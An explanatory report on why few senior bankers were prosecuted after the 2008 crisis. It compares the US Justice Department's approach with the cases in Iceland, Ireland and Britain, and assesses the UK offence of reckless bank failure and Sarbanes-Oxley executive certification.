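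Lowitt told the investigators that he had not fully understood the issue. ProPublica acknowledges that this may be a reasonable defence, but prosecutors, who never charged him, seem to have made little effort to test it. Three Lehman executives and a Federal Reserve official who had worked on keeping the bank supplied with cash told Eisinger that no federal investigator had interviewed them.

Rakoff thinks the department made intent sound harder to prove than it is. American law recognises "wilful blindness", which lets a jury treat people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided learning it. He suggests that a top banker who saw reports of mortgage fraud piling up might have avoided asking why his bank's mortgage securities still had the highest credit rating, because he did not want the answer. British parliamentarians called a similar excuse donning the blindfold. But the doctrine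 requires deliberate avoidance of clear evidence, so it would have helped against some bankers but not those who were merely incurious.

The department's other legal argument was weaker. Lanny Breuer, the head of its Criminal Division, told PBS that he had to prove that buyers relied on what the seller told them, and that this was difficult because the buyers were sophisticated investors. Rakoff replied that a criminal fraud case never requires proof of reliance. The appeals court that later reversed him in the Countrywide case agreed with him on this point, and Wesley noted that the Supreme Court had ruled out any such requirement.

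Top managers' distance from the evidence was a bigger obstacle. They were several levels above the people who assembled the securities, and the original loans often came from other companies. Prosecutors usually handle this as they would organised crime, by persuading a junior participant to cooperate and then working upwards. Rakoff's example is the price-fixing case at the food company Archer Daniels Midland, in which FBI agents took three years to reach the senior executives. Serageldin was easier to convict because he had seen a spreadsheet of false prices and his employer had reported him. The department did investigate people higher up, but it dropped those cases. It ended its case against Joseph Cassano, who had run AIG's financial products business, in 2010, and its case against Angelo Mozilo, the former head of Countrywide, in 2011.

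### Agents, money and easier cases

Building a case from junior employees up to executives takes experienced investigators. According to Rakoff, the FBI had more than 1,000 agents working on financial fraud before 2001, but it moved many of them to counter-terrorism after the September 11 attacks. The bureau later hired replacements, who needed time to learn the work. Congress passed a law that was supposed to provide hundreds of millions of dollars for prosecuting financial crime, but only $65 million arrived in 2010 and 2011. Prosecutors proposed a strike force for mortgage fraud, but the Justice Department instead set up a large coordinating committee that did almost no investigating.

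The prosecutors with the most expertise were in Manhattan, and they had better cases to work on in insider trading, where secret recordings had given them strong evidence. Under Preet Bharara, the office won all 80 of the insider-trading prosecutions that Eisinger counted. A former Manhattan prosecutor told him that such cases "made our careers, but they don't change the world". Rakoff, who once ran the office's securities fraud unit, guessed that any ambitious prosecutor with one insider-trading case and one financial-crisis case would put her energy into the insider trading.

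Washington also weakened the Lehman investigation by dividing it among three offices. People close to the investigation had the impression that a single lawyer was doing most of the work, but the Manhattan office says it assigned several people and ample resources.

National figures suggest that the Justice Department was still pursuing white-collar crime in general. TRAC's *Federal Prosecution of White-Collar Crimes Receiving Less and Less Attention* (2025), an analysis of case records, found 10,162 white-collar prosecutions in 2011, close to the 1995 peak of 10,909. White-collar cases fell from 17.6% of federal prosecutions in the mid-1990s to 9.4% in the three years to 2012, by ProPublica's count, but mainly because prosecutors brought many more cases of other kinds. TRAC's category includes tax fraud, health care fraud and identity theft, which rarely involve the head of a bank. A shortage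 of investigators therefore explains much of the lack of complex bank cases, but only because officials chose to use the investigators they had on other work.

### Deals with companies

In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors suspend charges against a company that pays a penalty and reforms. A non-prosecution agreement is similar, but prosecutors never file charges. The Justice Department made 242 such agreements between 2004 and 2012, compared with 26 in the previous 12 years, according to a study that ProPublica cites.

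In a typical case, as Rakoff describes it, prosecutors tell the company's lawyers that they suspect fraud. The company promises to cooperate and hires an outside law firm to investigate, often with a former prosecutor in charge. Six months later the firm reports that mistakes were made. The company pays and tightens its controls, and the case is effectively over. Nobody has tried to persuade a junior employee to testify against the boss. The law professor Brandon Garrett, who collected these agreements for his book *Too Big to Jail* (2014), found that prosecutors charged no individual employee in most of the cases.

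For a time, the Justice Department had tried to make companies help prosecute their staff. A 2003 memo by Larry Thompson, the deputy attorney general, let prosecutors reward companies that gave up legal privileges and stopped protecting suspected executives. In a case against 17 executives of the accounting firm KPMG, a judge found that prosecutors applying the policy had violated constitutional rights by pressing the firm to stop paying the executives' legal fees. He dismissed the charges against 13 of them, and the department then withdrew most of the policy.

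Defenders of the agreements say that billions of dollars in penalties and years of oversight can be a harsher punishment than an indictment. That may be true for the company, but the executives do not pay the penalty. Eisinger adds that years of settlements left prosecutors without the skills to win trials against the best law firms. The Bear Stearns defeat fits his argument, but it is only one case. The insider-trading cases count against it, since some of those defendants were also rich and well represented. Prosecutors could evidently still win when they had recordings and a simple story.

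### The fear of destroying a bank

Prosecutors came to favor deals over indicting companies in large part because of what happened to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron and shredded documents after Enron collapsed. Andersen had settled earlier cases over false accounts, and prosecutors indicted it after one of its executives told them that such settlements were just a cost of doing business. A jury convicted the firm in June 2002, and it closed within months, putting tens of thousands of people out of work. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later.

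Officials worried even more about charging a bank. In 2012 Breuer considered charging HSBC, which had handled money for drug cartels and countries under American sanctions. A senior Treasury official cautiously warned him that an indictment could cause wider problems in the financial system. HSBC paid almost $2 billion in fines and forfeited profits, and nobody went to prison. The following year the attorney general, Eric Holder, told Congress that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, since charges might damage the national or even the world economy. He soon backed away from the remark.

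Rakoff accepts that Holder was talking about institutions, and says the excuse is irrelevant for individuals because nobody thinks a big bank would collapse if prosecutors charged its chief executive. He is right about the direct effect, but the indirect effect was probably larger. Because prosecutors feared indicting companies, they settled with them, and the settlements tended to end the inquiry before it reached any person.

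### Were the cases there?

Breuer told his critics that "where there were cases to bring, we brought them". Rakoff does not claim to know that any particular executive was guilty, but he complains that the department did not say the executives were innocent and gave unsound reasons for not prosecuting them. He also suspects that prosecutors hesitated because the government had itself encouraged risky mortgages and arranged some of the rescue mergers, so an executive could plausibly say he had done what officials wanted.

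The two main critics disagree about prosecutors' ambition. Rakoff rejects the idea that prosecutors went easy on banks in the hope of lucrative jobs defending them, because convicting someone famous is the best way for a prosecutor to build a reputation. Eisinger found that the Justice Department's leaders feared losing, and a former prosecutor told him that prosecutors avoided defendants they thought guilty if the odds of winning were only about 70%. Both critics can be right, since an ambitious prosecutor wants a famous defendant and a case he or she is likely to win, and insider trading cases offered both.

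The department's defence is most convincing for chief executives who were far from the loans and surrounded by advisers, and least convincing for Lehman, where investigators had a specific public statement, a document that cast doubt on it and witnesses they never called. There were probably fewer provable cases against top bankers than the public believed. But the department did not investigate thoroughly enough to know how many there were, so the absence of convictions is poor evidence that there were none.

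### Policy since 2015

In September 2015 Sally Yates, then deputy attorney general, instructed prosecutors to focus on individuals from the start of an investigation. Companies had to turn over the facts about the employees involved to get any credit for cooperating, and prosecutors needed a senior official's approval to let individuals go uncharged. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Clarifies Policy on Prosecutions of Executives for Fraud* (2015) attributes the change to criticism that the Justice Department had taken large settlements without charging the people responsible. By then the time limit had passed for most crimes connected with the crisis. Yates's successors kept the focus on individuals but changed how much companies had to disclose. In 2018 Rod Rosenstein limited the requirement to people substantially involved, and in 2021 Lisa Monaco again required companies to disclose everyone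 involved.

Meanwhile the department was developing a different way to get evidence against individuals, by promising leniency to companies that reported themselves. Its Criminal Division has had such a policy since 2016 and revised it in May 2025. In March 2026 the department adopted a version for all criminal cases except antitrust. A company that promptly reports and remedies its own misconduct and cooperates fully will avoid prosecution unless there are aggravating circumstances, such as a recent criminal record. Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) explains that a company that narrowly misses these conditions can still get a non-prosecution agreement of under three years and at least half off the lowest recommended fine.

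The Justice Department's *Department of Justice Releases First-Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy for All Criminal Cases* states that the policy's purpose is to let prosecutors "quickly pursue culpable individuals". The policy could work well against a rogue trader whom the company is glad to report. It is less likely to work against a chief executive, because the evidence comes from an investigation that top management may control. Eisinger found that reports by outside law firms invariably cleared top executives.

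Lawyers who advise companies, including those at Holland & Knight (*DOJ Leaders Affirm New Approach to Corporate Criminal Enforcement*), say that charging individuals is still a priority for the Justice Department. In 2026 the department also created a National Fraud Enforcement Division and promised it specialist sections, data scientists and asset-recovery staff (Justice Department, 2026). These might fill some of the gaps in expertise that Rakoff described. The division will pursue companies as well as individuals, according to the law firm Sidley's *DOJ’s National Fraud Enforcement Division Issues Inaugural Memorandum*.

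But white-collar prosecutions have been falling for years under presidents of both parties. TRAC counted 4,332 in 2024, less than half the 2011 figure, and projected 3,862 for 2025. The Justice Department dropped 23,000 criminal investigations in the first six months of President Trump's second term as it shifted towards immigration (Morales and Armstrong, 2026, *Trump’s Justice Department Dropped 23,000 Criminal Investigations in Shift to Immigration*). Hundreds of these concerned terrorism, drugs or white-collar crime. Investigators are moving to other work, as they did after 2001.

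The administration has also cancelled enforcement actions it inherited against 205 corporations, according to *Trump Cancels Enforcement Against Corporate Criminal Defendants*, by the campaign group Public Citizen. CBS News' *You can't put a company in jail* reported in November 2026 that the department's third-ranking official, Stanley Woodward, had repeatedly intervened in pending criminal cases involving corporations. There is no sign in the falling totals that more executives are facing charges, as would be expected if the administration were sparing companies to focus on individuals.

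The new division's priorities also favour cases other than bank fraud. Law360's *DOJ Outlines New Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities* reported that a memo of October 1, 2026, requires prosecutors to give great weight to certain factors when they consider corporate fraud charges. These include harm to government programmes, threats to national security and immigration offences. None of those three would obviously cover a bank that misled its shareholders about bad mortgages.

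## Countries that put bankers on trial

American prosecutors did not convict the chief executive of any large bank over the 2008 crisis, but prosecutors in some other countries did. Lower courts in Iceland convicted the chief executives of the country's three biggest banks, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, and Ireland jailed the former head of Anglo Irish Bank. British prosecutors tried four Barclays executives and convicted none of them. They did convict traders of rigging interest rates, but British courts later overturned nearly all of those convictions.

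### Iceland's special prosecutor

In October 2008, 90% of Iceland's financial sector defaulted within a week, according to Fox Business' *Iceland seeks financial crash closure with last prosecution* (2018). The financial regulator took over Kaupthing, one of the three big banks, and dismissed its board. That December the state created a special prosecutor's office that also had police powers. Nobody answered the first advertisement for the job, which eventually went to Ólafur Hauksson, a policeman from a small fishing village.

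By 2010–2012 the special prosecutor, Hauksson, had about 100 staff and close to 200 cases in Iceland, a country of some 330,000 people. Gunnlaugsson (2016), in *How Did the Icelandic Criminal Justice System Respond to the Banking Collapse*, calculates that an American office of the same size relative to population would have had 100,000 staff. A parliamentary commission with full access to the financial system's documents also investigated, and it published a 2,300-page report in 2010. Even so, in a survey Gunnlaugsson ran in 2012, about 67% of Icelanders said that nothing would come of the special prosecutor's work.

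In the best-known case, the Icelandic bank Kaupthing announced on September 22, 2008, about two weeks before it collapsed, that a company belonging to Sheikh Mohammed Al Thani of Qatar had bought 5% of its shares for 25.6 billion krónur. Kaupthing had lent the money for the purchase, according to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* (2019). It lent half the price to another of Al Thani's companies and half to a company owned by Ólafur Ólafsson, a large shareholder in the bank. Those two companies passed the money to a third, which lent it to the buyer. Kaupthing had owned the shares, so it was in effect paying itself while the market saw a rich new investor. The board's credit committee had not given the required approval for the loan to Ólafsson's company, and the bank had taken little or no security for it.

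Prosecutors treated Al Thani as a witness and charged Ólafsson and three Kaupthing executives. Investigators spent almost three years on the case, tapping phones and searching hundreds of thousands of documents. The charges were breach of trust, for lending the bank's money without authority or security, and market manipulation, for misrepresenting the share sale. In February 2015 Iceland's Supreme Court sentenced the chief executive, Hreiðar Már Sigurðsson, to five and a half years and the chairman, Sigurður Einarsson, to four. Ólafsson and the head of the Luxembourg subsidiary got four and a half years each.

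Breach of trust suited these facts because prosecutors could check each loan against the committee's approvals. American prosecutors, by contrast, generally had to prove deliberate deception. A second Kaupthing case also concerned the bank's support for its own share price. Kaupthing's purchases made up more than 42% of all trading in its shares on the Icelandic exchange between November 2007 and October 2008, according to the news site Vísir. The Supreme Court found all nine defendants guilty, The Independent reported in *Iceland to sentence ninth banker found guilty of market manipulation* (2016).

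By October 2018, Icelandic courts had sentenced 31 people to a combined 99 years in prison, though six cases were still on appeal. Those convicted served much of their time outside an ordinary prison. After a year in an open prison, the four men in the Al Thani case moved to a halfway house, helped by a new law that let prisoners in general transfer earlier. They were due to move to electronic monitoring in November 2016, less than two years after the Supreme Court's judgment.

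Impartial judges were hard to find in Iceland, a small country where so many people had lost money. In 2019 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the Al Thani defendants' trial had been unfair because one Supreme Court judge lacked impartiality. *EIT* (2019), a notice from the Finnish bar association Asianajajaliitto, attributes this to the judge's son's job. The court rejected the defendants' complaints about access to documents and missing witnesses. In *Sigríður Elín Sigfúsdóttir v. Iceland* (2020), the court found another banker's trial unfair because a judge had lost heavily in the collapse. But in *Lárus Welding v. Iceland* (2026), it found nothing wrong with the use of an expert lay judge. The two rulings against Iceland were about the judges' impartiality and do not show that the bankers were innocent.

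Iceland also put its former prime minister, Geir Haarde, on trial. A special court convicted him on one of four charges but imposed no punishment (JURIST's *Iceland ex-PM convicted of single charge over role in banking collapse* (2012)).

### Anglo Irish Bank

Ireland's bank rescue cost taxpayers €64 billion, almost 40% of a year's economic output. The main prosecutions concerned Anglo Irish Bank, a property lender that the state nationalised in January 2009. As depositors withdrew their money in September 2008, Anglo sent funds to another lender, Irish Life and Permanent, whose insurance arm deposited them back at Anglo. Anglo's accounts then showed this money as €7.2 billion of customer deposits.

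In July 2016, after a 74-day trial, a judge jailed three bankers for conspiring to defraud investors through this scheme (Fortune's *Ireland jails three top bankers* (2016)). Willie McAteer, Anglo's former finance director, got three and a half years. Denis Casey, who had run Irish Life and Permanent, got two years and nine months. David Drumm, Anglo's chief executive, had moved to the United States, and Ireland had to extradite him. In June 2018 a jury convicted him of conspiracy to defraud and false accounting, and he got six years. He accepted that the transfers had happened but denied that they were dishonest.

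The case against Anglo's former chairman, Seán FitzPatrick, collapsed. Prosecutors accused him of misleading the bank's auditors about the size of loans connected to him. In May 2017, after 126 days of trial, the judge directed the jury to acquit him. Investigators from the Office of the Director of Corporate Enforcement, a small state agency, had coached witnesses, and the lead investigator had shredded documents. Because the jury did not weigh the evidence, the acquittal is a better guide to the quality of the investigation than to the strength of the original suspicion. Ireland later replaced the agency with a new one that had stronger powers.

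An earlier Anglo case resembled the Al Thani affair but ended in two convictions. In 2014 a jury found that McAteer and another executive had illegally lent money to ten customers to buy Anglo's own shares, and it acquitted FitzPatrick of related charges. The judge ordered community service instead of prison because he thought the financial regulator had led the two men into error. Rakoff similarly suspected that official encouragement had made American prosecutors hesitate.

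### Britain's acquittals and overturned convictions

Barclays avoided a government bailout in 2008 by raising more than £11 billion from investors, including Qatar. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) alleged that executives had disguised £322 million in extra fees to the Qataris as payments for advice. In 2017 it charged the former chief executive, John Varley, and three colleagues. The judge ruled that the evidence against Varley was too weak to go to a jury, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2019. A jury acquitted Roger Jenkins, Thomas Kalaris and Richard Boath in February 2020. They had argued that the advisory agreements were genuine and that lawyers had been involved in them, a defence that also protects many American executives.

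The SFO's cases over benchmark interest rates mostly involved less senior people. LIBOR was an average of the rates at which large banks estimated they could borrow, and EURIBOR was the equivalent for the euro. Contracts worth more than $300 trillion used LIBOR, so tiny changes could be valuable. In an American case described in the UK Supreme Court's *R v Hayes; R v Palombo* (2025), a Deutsche Bank employee submitted 4.295% instead of 4.29% to help the bank's traders. That raised the published rate by about 0.0006 percentage points, worth roughly $8,000 on the $15 billion of one-month contracts involved.

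Between 2013 and 2019 the SFO prosecuted 20 people. Juries convicted seven, two pleaded guilty, and the other 11 were acquitted. Tom Hayes, who traded for UBS and Citigroup in Tokyo, received the longest sentence, 14 years, which the Court of Appeal cut to 11.

In July 2025 the Supreme Court quashed the convictions of Hayes and Carlo Palombo, a former Barclays trader, because of a legal error about what makes an estimate dishonest. On a given day a bank might reasonably believe that it could borrow at any rate between, for example, 4.28% and 4.30%. Hayes admitted asking for figures within such a range that suited his trades, but he denied asking anyone to submit a rate they did not believe. The judge told the jury that, as a matter of law, a figure could not be genuine if the submitter took any account of a trader's commercial interests. The Supreme Court held that whether a figure was genuine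 was a question of fact about what the submitter really thought. The jury could have treated the trading motive as evidence of a false opinion, but the judge could not require it to, and his direction took away Hayes's main defence.

The court also said there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted both men. The SFO decided against a retrial, partly because they had already served their sentences. In October 2026 the Court of Appeal quashed five more convictions, including Jonathan Mathew's. *Court of Appeal praises CCRC as five city traders’ convictions are quashed* (Criminal Cases Review Commission, 2026) describes him as a junior trader. Two days later the court quashed the conviction of Christian Bittar, a former Deutsche Bank trader, even though he had pleaded guilty. *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned* (Harris-Davison, 2026)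 reports that he argued he had entered his plea on the wrong legal basis.

Of the nine convictions, only that of Peter Johnson, who also pleaded guilty, still stands. The Serious Fraud Office's *Response to Supreme Court judgment* (2025) calls it safe, but the SFO had said the same of Bittar's. Future prosecutors will have a more specific law to use. The Financial Services Act 2012 made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly make a false or misleading statement for the purpose of setting a benchmark.

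### The crime of causing a bank to fail

None of these cases tested whether running a bank recklessly should itself be a crime. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, supported making it one because the bankers involved in the crisis had "got away with it" (Kingsley Napley's *Recklessness law will not stop bankers getting away with it* (2014)). Section 36 of the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013*, in force since March 7, 2016, requires prosecutors to prove five things:

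1. The defendant was a senior manager of a UK bank, building society or major investment firm.
2. The defendant took a decision about how the business was run, agreed to it, or failed to take available steps to stop it.
3. At the time, the defendant was aware of a risk that carrying out the decision might cause the institution to fail.
4. The defendant's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in that position.
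5. Carrying out the decision did cause the institution to fail.

The maximum sentence is seven years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both. A manager meets the second element by agreeing to the decision, or by staying silent when they could have stopped it, so the fact that everyone agreed is no excuse.

The third and fifth elements are much harder to prove. Suppose a bank doubles its property lending, funds it with short-term borrowing and then buys a rival. Two years later a recession starts, lenders panic and the bank collapses. Prosecutors must show beyond reasonable doubt that a particular decision caused the failure, while the defence can blame the other decisions, the recession or the panic. Prosecutors must also show that the defendant saw a risk of the whole bank failing, not just of some losses. An executive who never asked how bad things could get may therefore escape conviction,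 however incompetent that was. If the executive commissioned a report on the danger, it is evidence of awareness, but it also makes it easier to argue that his or her conduct was reasonable.

The definition of failure is also narrow. It covers insolvency, the use of the Bank of England's formal powers over failing banks, and cases where the deposit compensation scheme treats the bank as unable to pay. If the government simply bought new shares in a struggling bank, as it did with RBS in 2008, the offence might not apply.

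George Osborne, then chancellor, said managers who caused their bank to fail should face jail. In Financial Reporter's *'Reckless' senior bankers face jail under new law*, Greg Brandman of the law firm Eversheds thought a successful prosecution very unlikely. The barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court also did not expect many cases, in *Prosecuting bankers under the banking reform act 2013*. More than ten years later, no prosecutor appears to have charged anyone under section 36, but few British banks have failed in that time, so this is limited evidence against the law. The best-known failure, the UK arm of Silicon Valley Bank, got into trouble in 2023 because of a run on its American parent.

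### Making the company guilty

A newer British law makes it easier to convict companies. Under the old rule, a company was usually guilty of a crime such as fraud only if someone who counted as its "directing mind" had committed it. The SFO also charged Barclays itself over the Qatari fees, but the courts threw out that case in 2018. Even the chief executive and finance director did not count as the directing mind for the fundraising, because the board had kept the final say. The rule favoured large companies, where authority is widely shared.

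Since December 2023, section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 has made a company guilty too if a senior manager commits an economic crime while acting within the actual or apparent scope of his or her authority. The Act defines a senior manager as anyone with a significant role in running a substantial part of the organisation, which is a wider group than the bankers whom regulators approve. The government proposed in 2025 to extend the rule to all crimes.

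The rule lets prosecutors charge the company as well as the manager, but it doesn't make the manager easier to convict. It applies only if the manager has committed the crime, so prosecutors need the same proof of his or her knowledge and dishonesty as before. They may even be tempted to settle with the company and not prosecute the manager, as American prosecutors often did. It is unclear how much prosecutors use the rule. The Serious Fraud Office (2026), replying to a freedom of information request, would neither confirm nor deny having opened any investigation that relied on it.

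### Law, resources and political will

Iceland had three things that prosecutors elsewhere lacked: an offence, breach of trust, that fitted what its bankers had done, a special prosecutor with a large staff, and a furious public. Iosif Kovras, who ran a research project on accountability after economic crises, told Fox Business that Iceland's sudden crash made it easier to gather evidence. He thought Ireland's slower crisis did not create the same political urgency. In both countries, the state had taken over the failed banks, so prosecutors had little reason to fear that charges would destroy the banks.

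Political will alone was not enough. Britain's Serious Fraud Office pursued benchmark traders for more than a decade, but courts overturned most of its convictions because trial judges had misdirected juries. Ireland's case against Seán FitzPatrick, the former chairman of Anglo Irish Bank, failed because investigators made mistakes that experienced staff might have avoided. Access to a failed bank's records does not guarantee a prosecution either, since American investigators had Lehman's records and brought no charges.

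Most of the successful cases against bank leaders concerned specific transactions that made a bank look healthier than it was, such as a share sale that the bank itself funded or deposits that went round in a circle. Many of these transactions took place in the last weeks before the collapse, after the banks had already made the loans that ruined them. Prosecutors were much more successful against executives who disguised a bank's condition than against those whose earlier decisions had caused it.

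## Making executives sign for the accounts

Executives who hide a company's true condition are easier to hold responsible if they have personally vouched for its accounts. Congress applied this idea in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, after Enron, WorldCom and other American companies were found to have published false figures. The act requires the chief executive and finance chief of every company that files regular reports with the SEC to certify each quarterly and annual report. The rule covers banks too, and the heads of Lehman Brothers and Countrywide signed these certifications in the years before the 2008 crisis.

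### What the two executives certify

The Act has two certification rules, which lawyers know by their section numbers. Under section 302, which the SEC enforces through civil cases, each of the two executives states that:

1. he or she has reviewed the report;
2. as far as he or she knows, it contains no important false statement or misleading omission;
3. as far as he or she knows, the financial information fairly presents the company's condition;
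4. the signers are responsible for controls that bring important information to their attention, and have evaluated whether those controls work;
5. they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the financial controls, and about any fraud by managers or by staff with a significant role in those controls.

The third statement covers more than compliance with accounting rules. According to the SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), a company must also choose suitable accounting policies and add whatever information investors need for an accurate picture. An executive who says that nobody mentioned the losses has still, in the fourth statement, vouched for the system that should have revealed them.

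Section 906, a criminal law, requires a shorter certification that the report fully complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet these requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, or up to 20 years and $5 million if they do so "willfully".

The difference between the two offences is narrow. If a finance chief certifies accounts that she knows include $50 million of sales that never happened, that is enough for the ten-year offence. According to Salky and Rosman's *Is Sarbanes-Oxley Vulnerable to Constitutional Challenge?* (2004), prosecutors accept that for the 20-year offence they must also prove she knew the law prohibited what she was doing. Probably few finance chiefs would know the sales were fake without also knowing that certifying them was illegal.

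Knowingly and wilfully filing a false report was already a crime before 2002, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. The main additions in 2002 were a longer maximum sentence and a signature that shows who vouched for the figures. Prosecutors still have to prove what the signer knew, and proving knowledge was the main obstacle in the cases against American bankers.

### The signatures below the signature

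Because finance chiefs at large companies cannot personally check every sale, many ask their subordinates to sign too, which lawyers call sub-certification. *One More Anniversary* (Lynn, 2022) notes that neither the Act nor the SEC's rules require it.

Suppose a finance chief has to certify the annual report on March 1. In February she asks the finance directors of four divisions to confirm in writing that their division's figures are complete and that they know of no fraud. The directors ask the same of their controllers, who ask the managers who record sales. By the end of the month she has 60 signed statements. One is false, because a controller who was short of his target counted $40 million of unfinished orders as sales. When she certifies the report, her certification is wrong too, but she doesn't know it.

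The 60 statements are good evidence for her in a criminal case, since they show that the people closest to the figures told her they were right. Lynn notes that more specific statements help more. They protect her less under section 302, because the SEC can still ask whether her controls were any good. In a 2004 case, the SEC signalled that a chief executive must do more than get a bare assurance from a senior colleague.

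She would lose most of this protection if the controller had refused to sign, or had added a note about the unfinished orders and she had received it. Sub-certification can therefore force staff to report problems to their superiors, which is its best justification. It can also become a routine in which everyone signs because everyone else has. Lynn acknowledges that some people see it as a way for the two top executives to pass responsibility down to their staff. Used that way, it resembles the "accountability firewall" that British parliamentarians complained about, because the paperwork serves as proof that the boss did not know about a problem.

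### The trial of Richard Scrushy

Scrushy founded and ran HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals based in Alabama, and he was the first chief executive charged under the Act. HealthSouth had overstated its earnings by $2.7 billion. Staff called the false entries "dirt" or "pixie dust" and met each quarter to work out how much they needed, according to CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted*. Fifteen former executives pleaded guilty, including five former finance chiefs. All five testified against Scrushy, and one had secretly recorded him for the FBI.

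The 2003 indictment had 85 counts, three of them under section 906. Prosecutors alleged that Scrushy wilfully certified one false quarterly report, caused two other executives to certify the next, and later tried to get the finance chief to certify an amended version. He argued that phrases such as "willfully certifies" and "fairly presents" were too vague for a criminal law. Salky and Rosman, both defence lawyers, expected that argument to fail, partly because nobody has to sign. An executive who doubts the accounts can hold the report back. The company then faces a fine of only $100 a day, though investors would probably punish it far more.

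Scrushy faced 36 counts by the end of the trial. His lawyers conceded that fraud had occurred but blamed "rats in the accounting department", who they said had hidden it from him and the auditors (PBS NewsHour's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges*). On June 28, 2005, after 21 days of deliberation, the jury acquitted him on all counts.

The verdict is weak evidence about certification in particular, because the ordinary fraud charges failed too. Scrushy was a local celebrity who had given more than $20 million to good causes, and the main witnesses were admitted fraudsters. The jury also had to work through a 37-page verdict form. A securities lawyer said in The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* that if jurors had decided Scrushy knew about the fraud, a conviction for false certification would have been the next logical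 step. They did not, so the certification charge failed as well. In 2009, an Alabama judge in a shareholders' lawsuit, where the standard of proof is lower, held him responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion.

The Act may have had more effect inside HealthSouth than in the courtroom. CBS News reports that in mid-2002, lower-level workers balked at continuing the fraud as the new law introduced stiff penalties. Those workers did not have to sign the company's reports.

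### How often anyone enforces it

There does not seem to be a published count of section 906 prosecutions. Four years after the Act, Madigan, in *SOX*, found that only a handful of cases under it had reached court. Later cases have had mixed results, and they follow a pattern:

- In 2017 a jury convicted the finance chief of a listed company of inflating a measure of cash flow. The economics consultancy Compass Lexecon (2017) lists two counts of false certification among the convictions, alongside securities fraud, false reports and conspiracy.
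- Jeffrey Wilson, a company officer, received ten years for 21 counts that included false certification. An appeals court upheld the outcome, as Justia's *United States v. Wilson* (2018) records. His certification charge was the lesser, "knowing" offence.
- Cary Peterson, who ran a very small listed company, received 52 months for two counts of false certification and one of securities fraud (Justice Department's *Microcap Company CEO Sentenced to 52 Months in Prison for Securities Fraud*).
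- Gary Winemaster, the former head of an Illinois manufacturer accused of inflating revenue by $24 million, was cleared by a judge on every count, according to the Daily Herald's *Ex-CEO of suburban Chicago company acquitted in federal case*.

Prosecutors also charged fraud in each of these cases. They could probably have brought all four without section 906, so the convictions are weak evidence that requiring a signature made anyone easier to punish.

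The SEC has less to prove, because section 302 covers carelessness as well as deliberate lies. It could act, for example, against an executive who signed without reading. Posner's *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications* describes a complaint alleging that a chief executive did this, though it also alleged forged audit reports. According to McLaughlin (2016), a federal appeals court in 2016 took a broad view of signers' liability for false certifications and their duty to repay bonuses after misconduct.

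The SEC has made little use of this power. Steinberg and Steinberg (2025) reviewed more than two decades of enforcement in *Unflexed Muscle* and found almost no certification cases against executives of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. In a post for CLS Blue Sky Blog, they count fewer than two dozen certification actions against chief executives and finance chiefs between 2020 and 2024. The SEC filed 1,367 enforcement actions of all kinds in 2023 and 2024 alone. It has never brought a case solely because an executive certified carelessly, and it seems to have brought only one solely for a knowingly false certification.

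Steinberg and Steinberg blame a deliberate policy of sparing senior people at large companies. Their figures show that enforcement is rare, but not how many false certifications went unpunished, and large companies may also have better controls. Still, the SEC never brings a case under the carelessness rule alone, so executives have little reason to fear it.

### Did signing make accounts more honest?

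The best chance to study signing by itself came just before the Act. On June 27, 2002, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent reports. The deadline for 691 of the companies was August 14, and the officers of all but one, which was in liquidation, either filed or got an extension (Mondo Visione's *SEC Staff Completes Processing of CEO CFO Statements*).

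Researchers used event studies to see how investors responded. An event study compares a share's return on a given day with the return expected from its usual relationship with the market. If a share that normally matches the market rises 3% on a day when the market rises 1%, its "abnormal" return is 2%. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found no significant reaction, whether or not a company had certified on time. But Beverly Hirtle (2006), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, found significant positive returns at the 42 banking groups covered by the order. She suggested that certification made banks more transparent to investors.

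Hirtle's result is encouraging for those who want bankers to sign for their accounts, but 42 banks in one turbulent summer is a small sample. Share prices can also show only whether investors found the signatures reassuring, not whether executives prepared the next set of accounts more carefully.

The most useful study on this is *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008), which distinguishes two ways to raise reported profit. Suppose a company is $20 million short of its profit target. It can cut its estimate of the bills customers won't pay from $30 million to $10 million, which adds $20 million to profit without changing anything in the business. This is accrual manipulation, since accruals are the part of profit that has not yet turned into cash. Or it can cancel $20 million of research or advertising, which raises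 profit by the same amount and keeps the accounts accurate, but may leave the company worse off later.

Cohen and colleagues estimated what each company's accruals, production costs and discretionary spending should have been, given its size, sales and industry, and treated any difference from the actual figures as a sign of manipulation. Accrual manipulation rose steadily from 1987 until 2002, then fell significantly. Manipulation through real business decisions had been declining but rose significantly after the Act. The same shift appeared among companies that only just reached an earnings target. In a survey of 401 financial executives by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, published in 2005, about 80% said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet a target.

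An executive can truthfully sign accounts that benefit from a cancelled research project, so this shift is what one would expect if executives had become afraid of certifying false figures. But several other changes could have produced the same shift. The Act also created a new regulator for auditors, strengthened audit committees and, in section 404, required companies to report on their financial controls, with an auditor's opinion for larger ones. Some of the fall in accrual manipulation might have happened anyway, because it had been unusually high shortly before the Act and Arthur Andersen had just collapsed.

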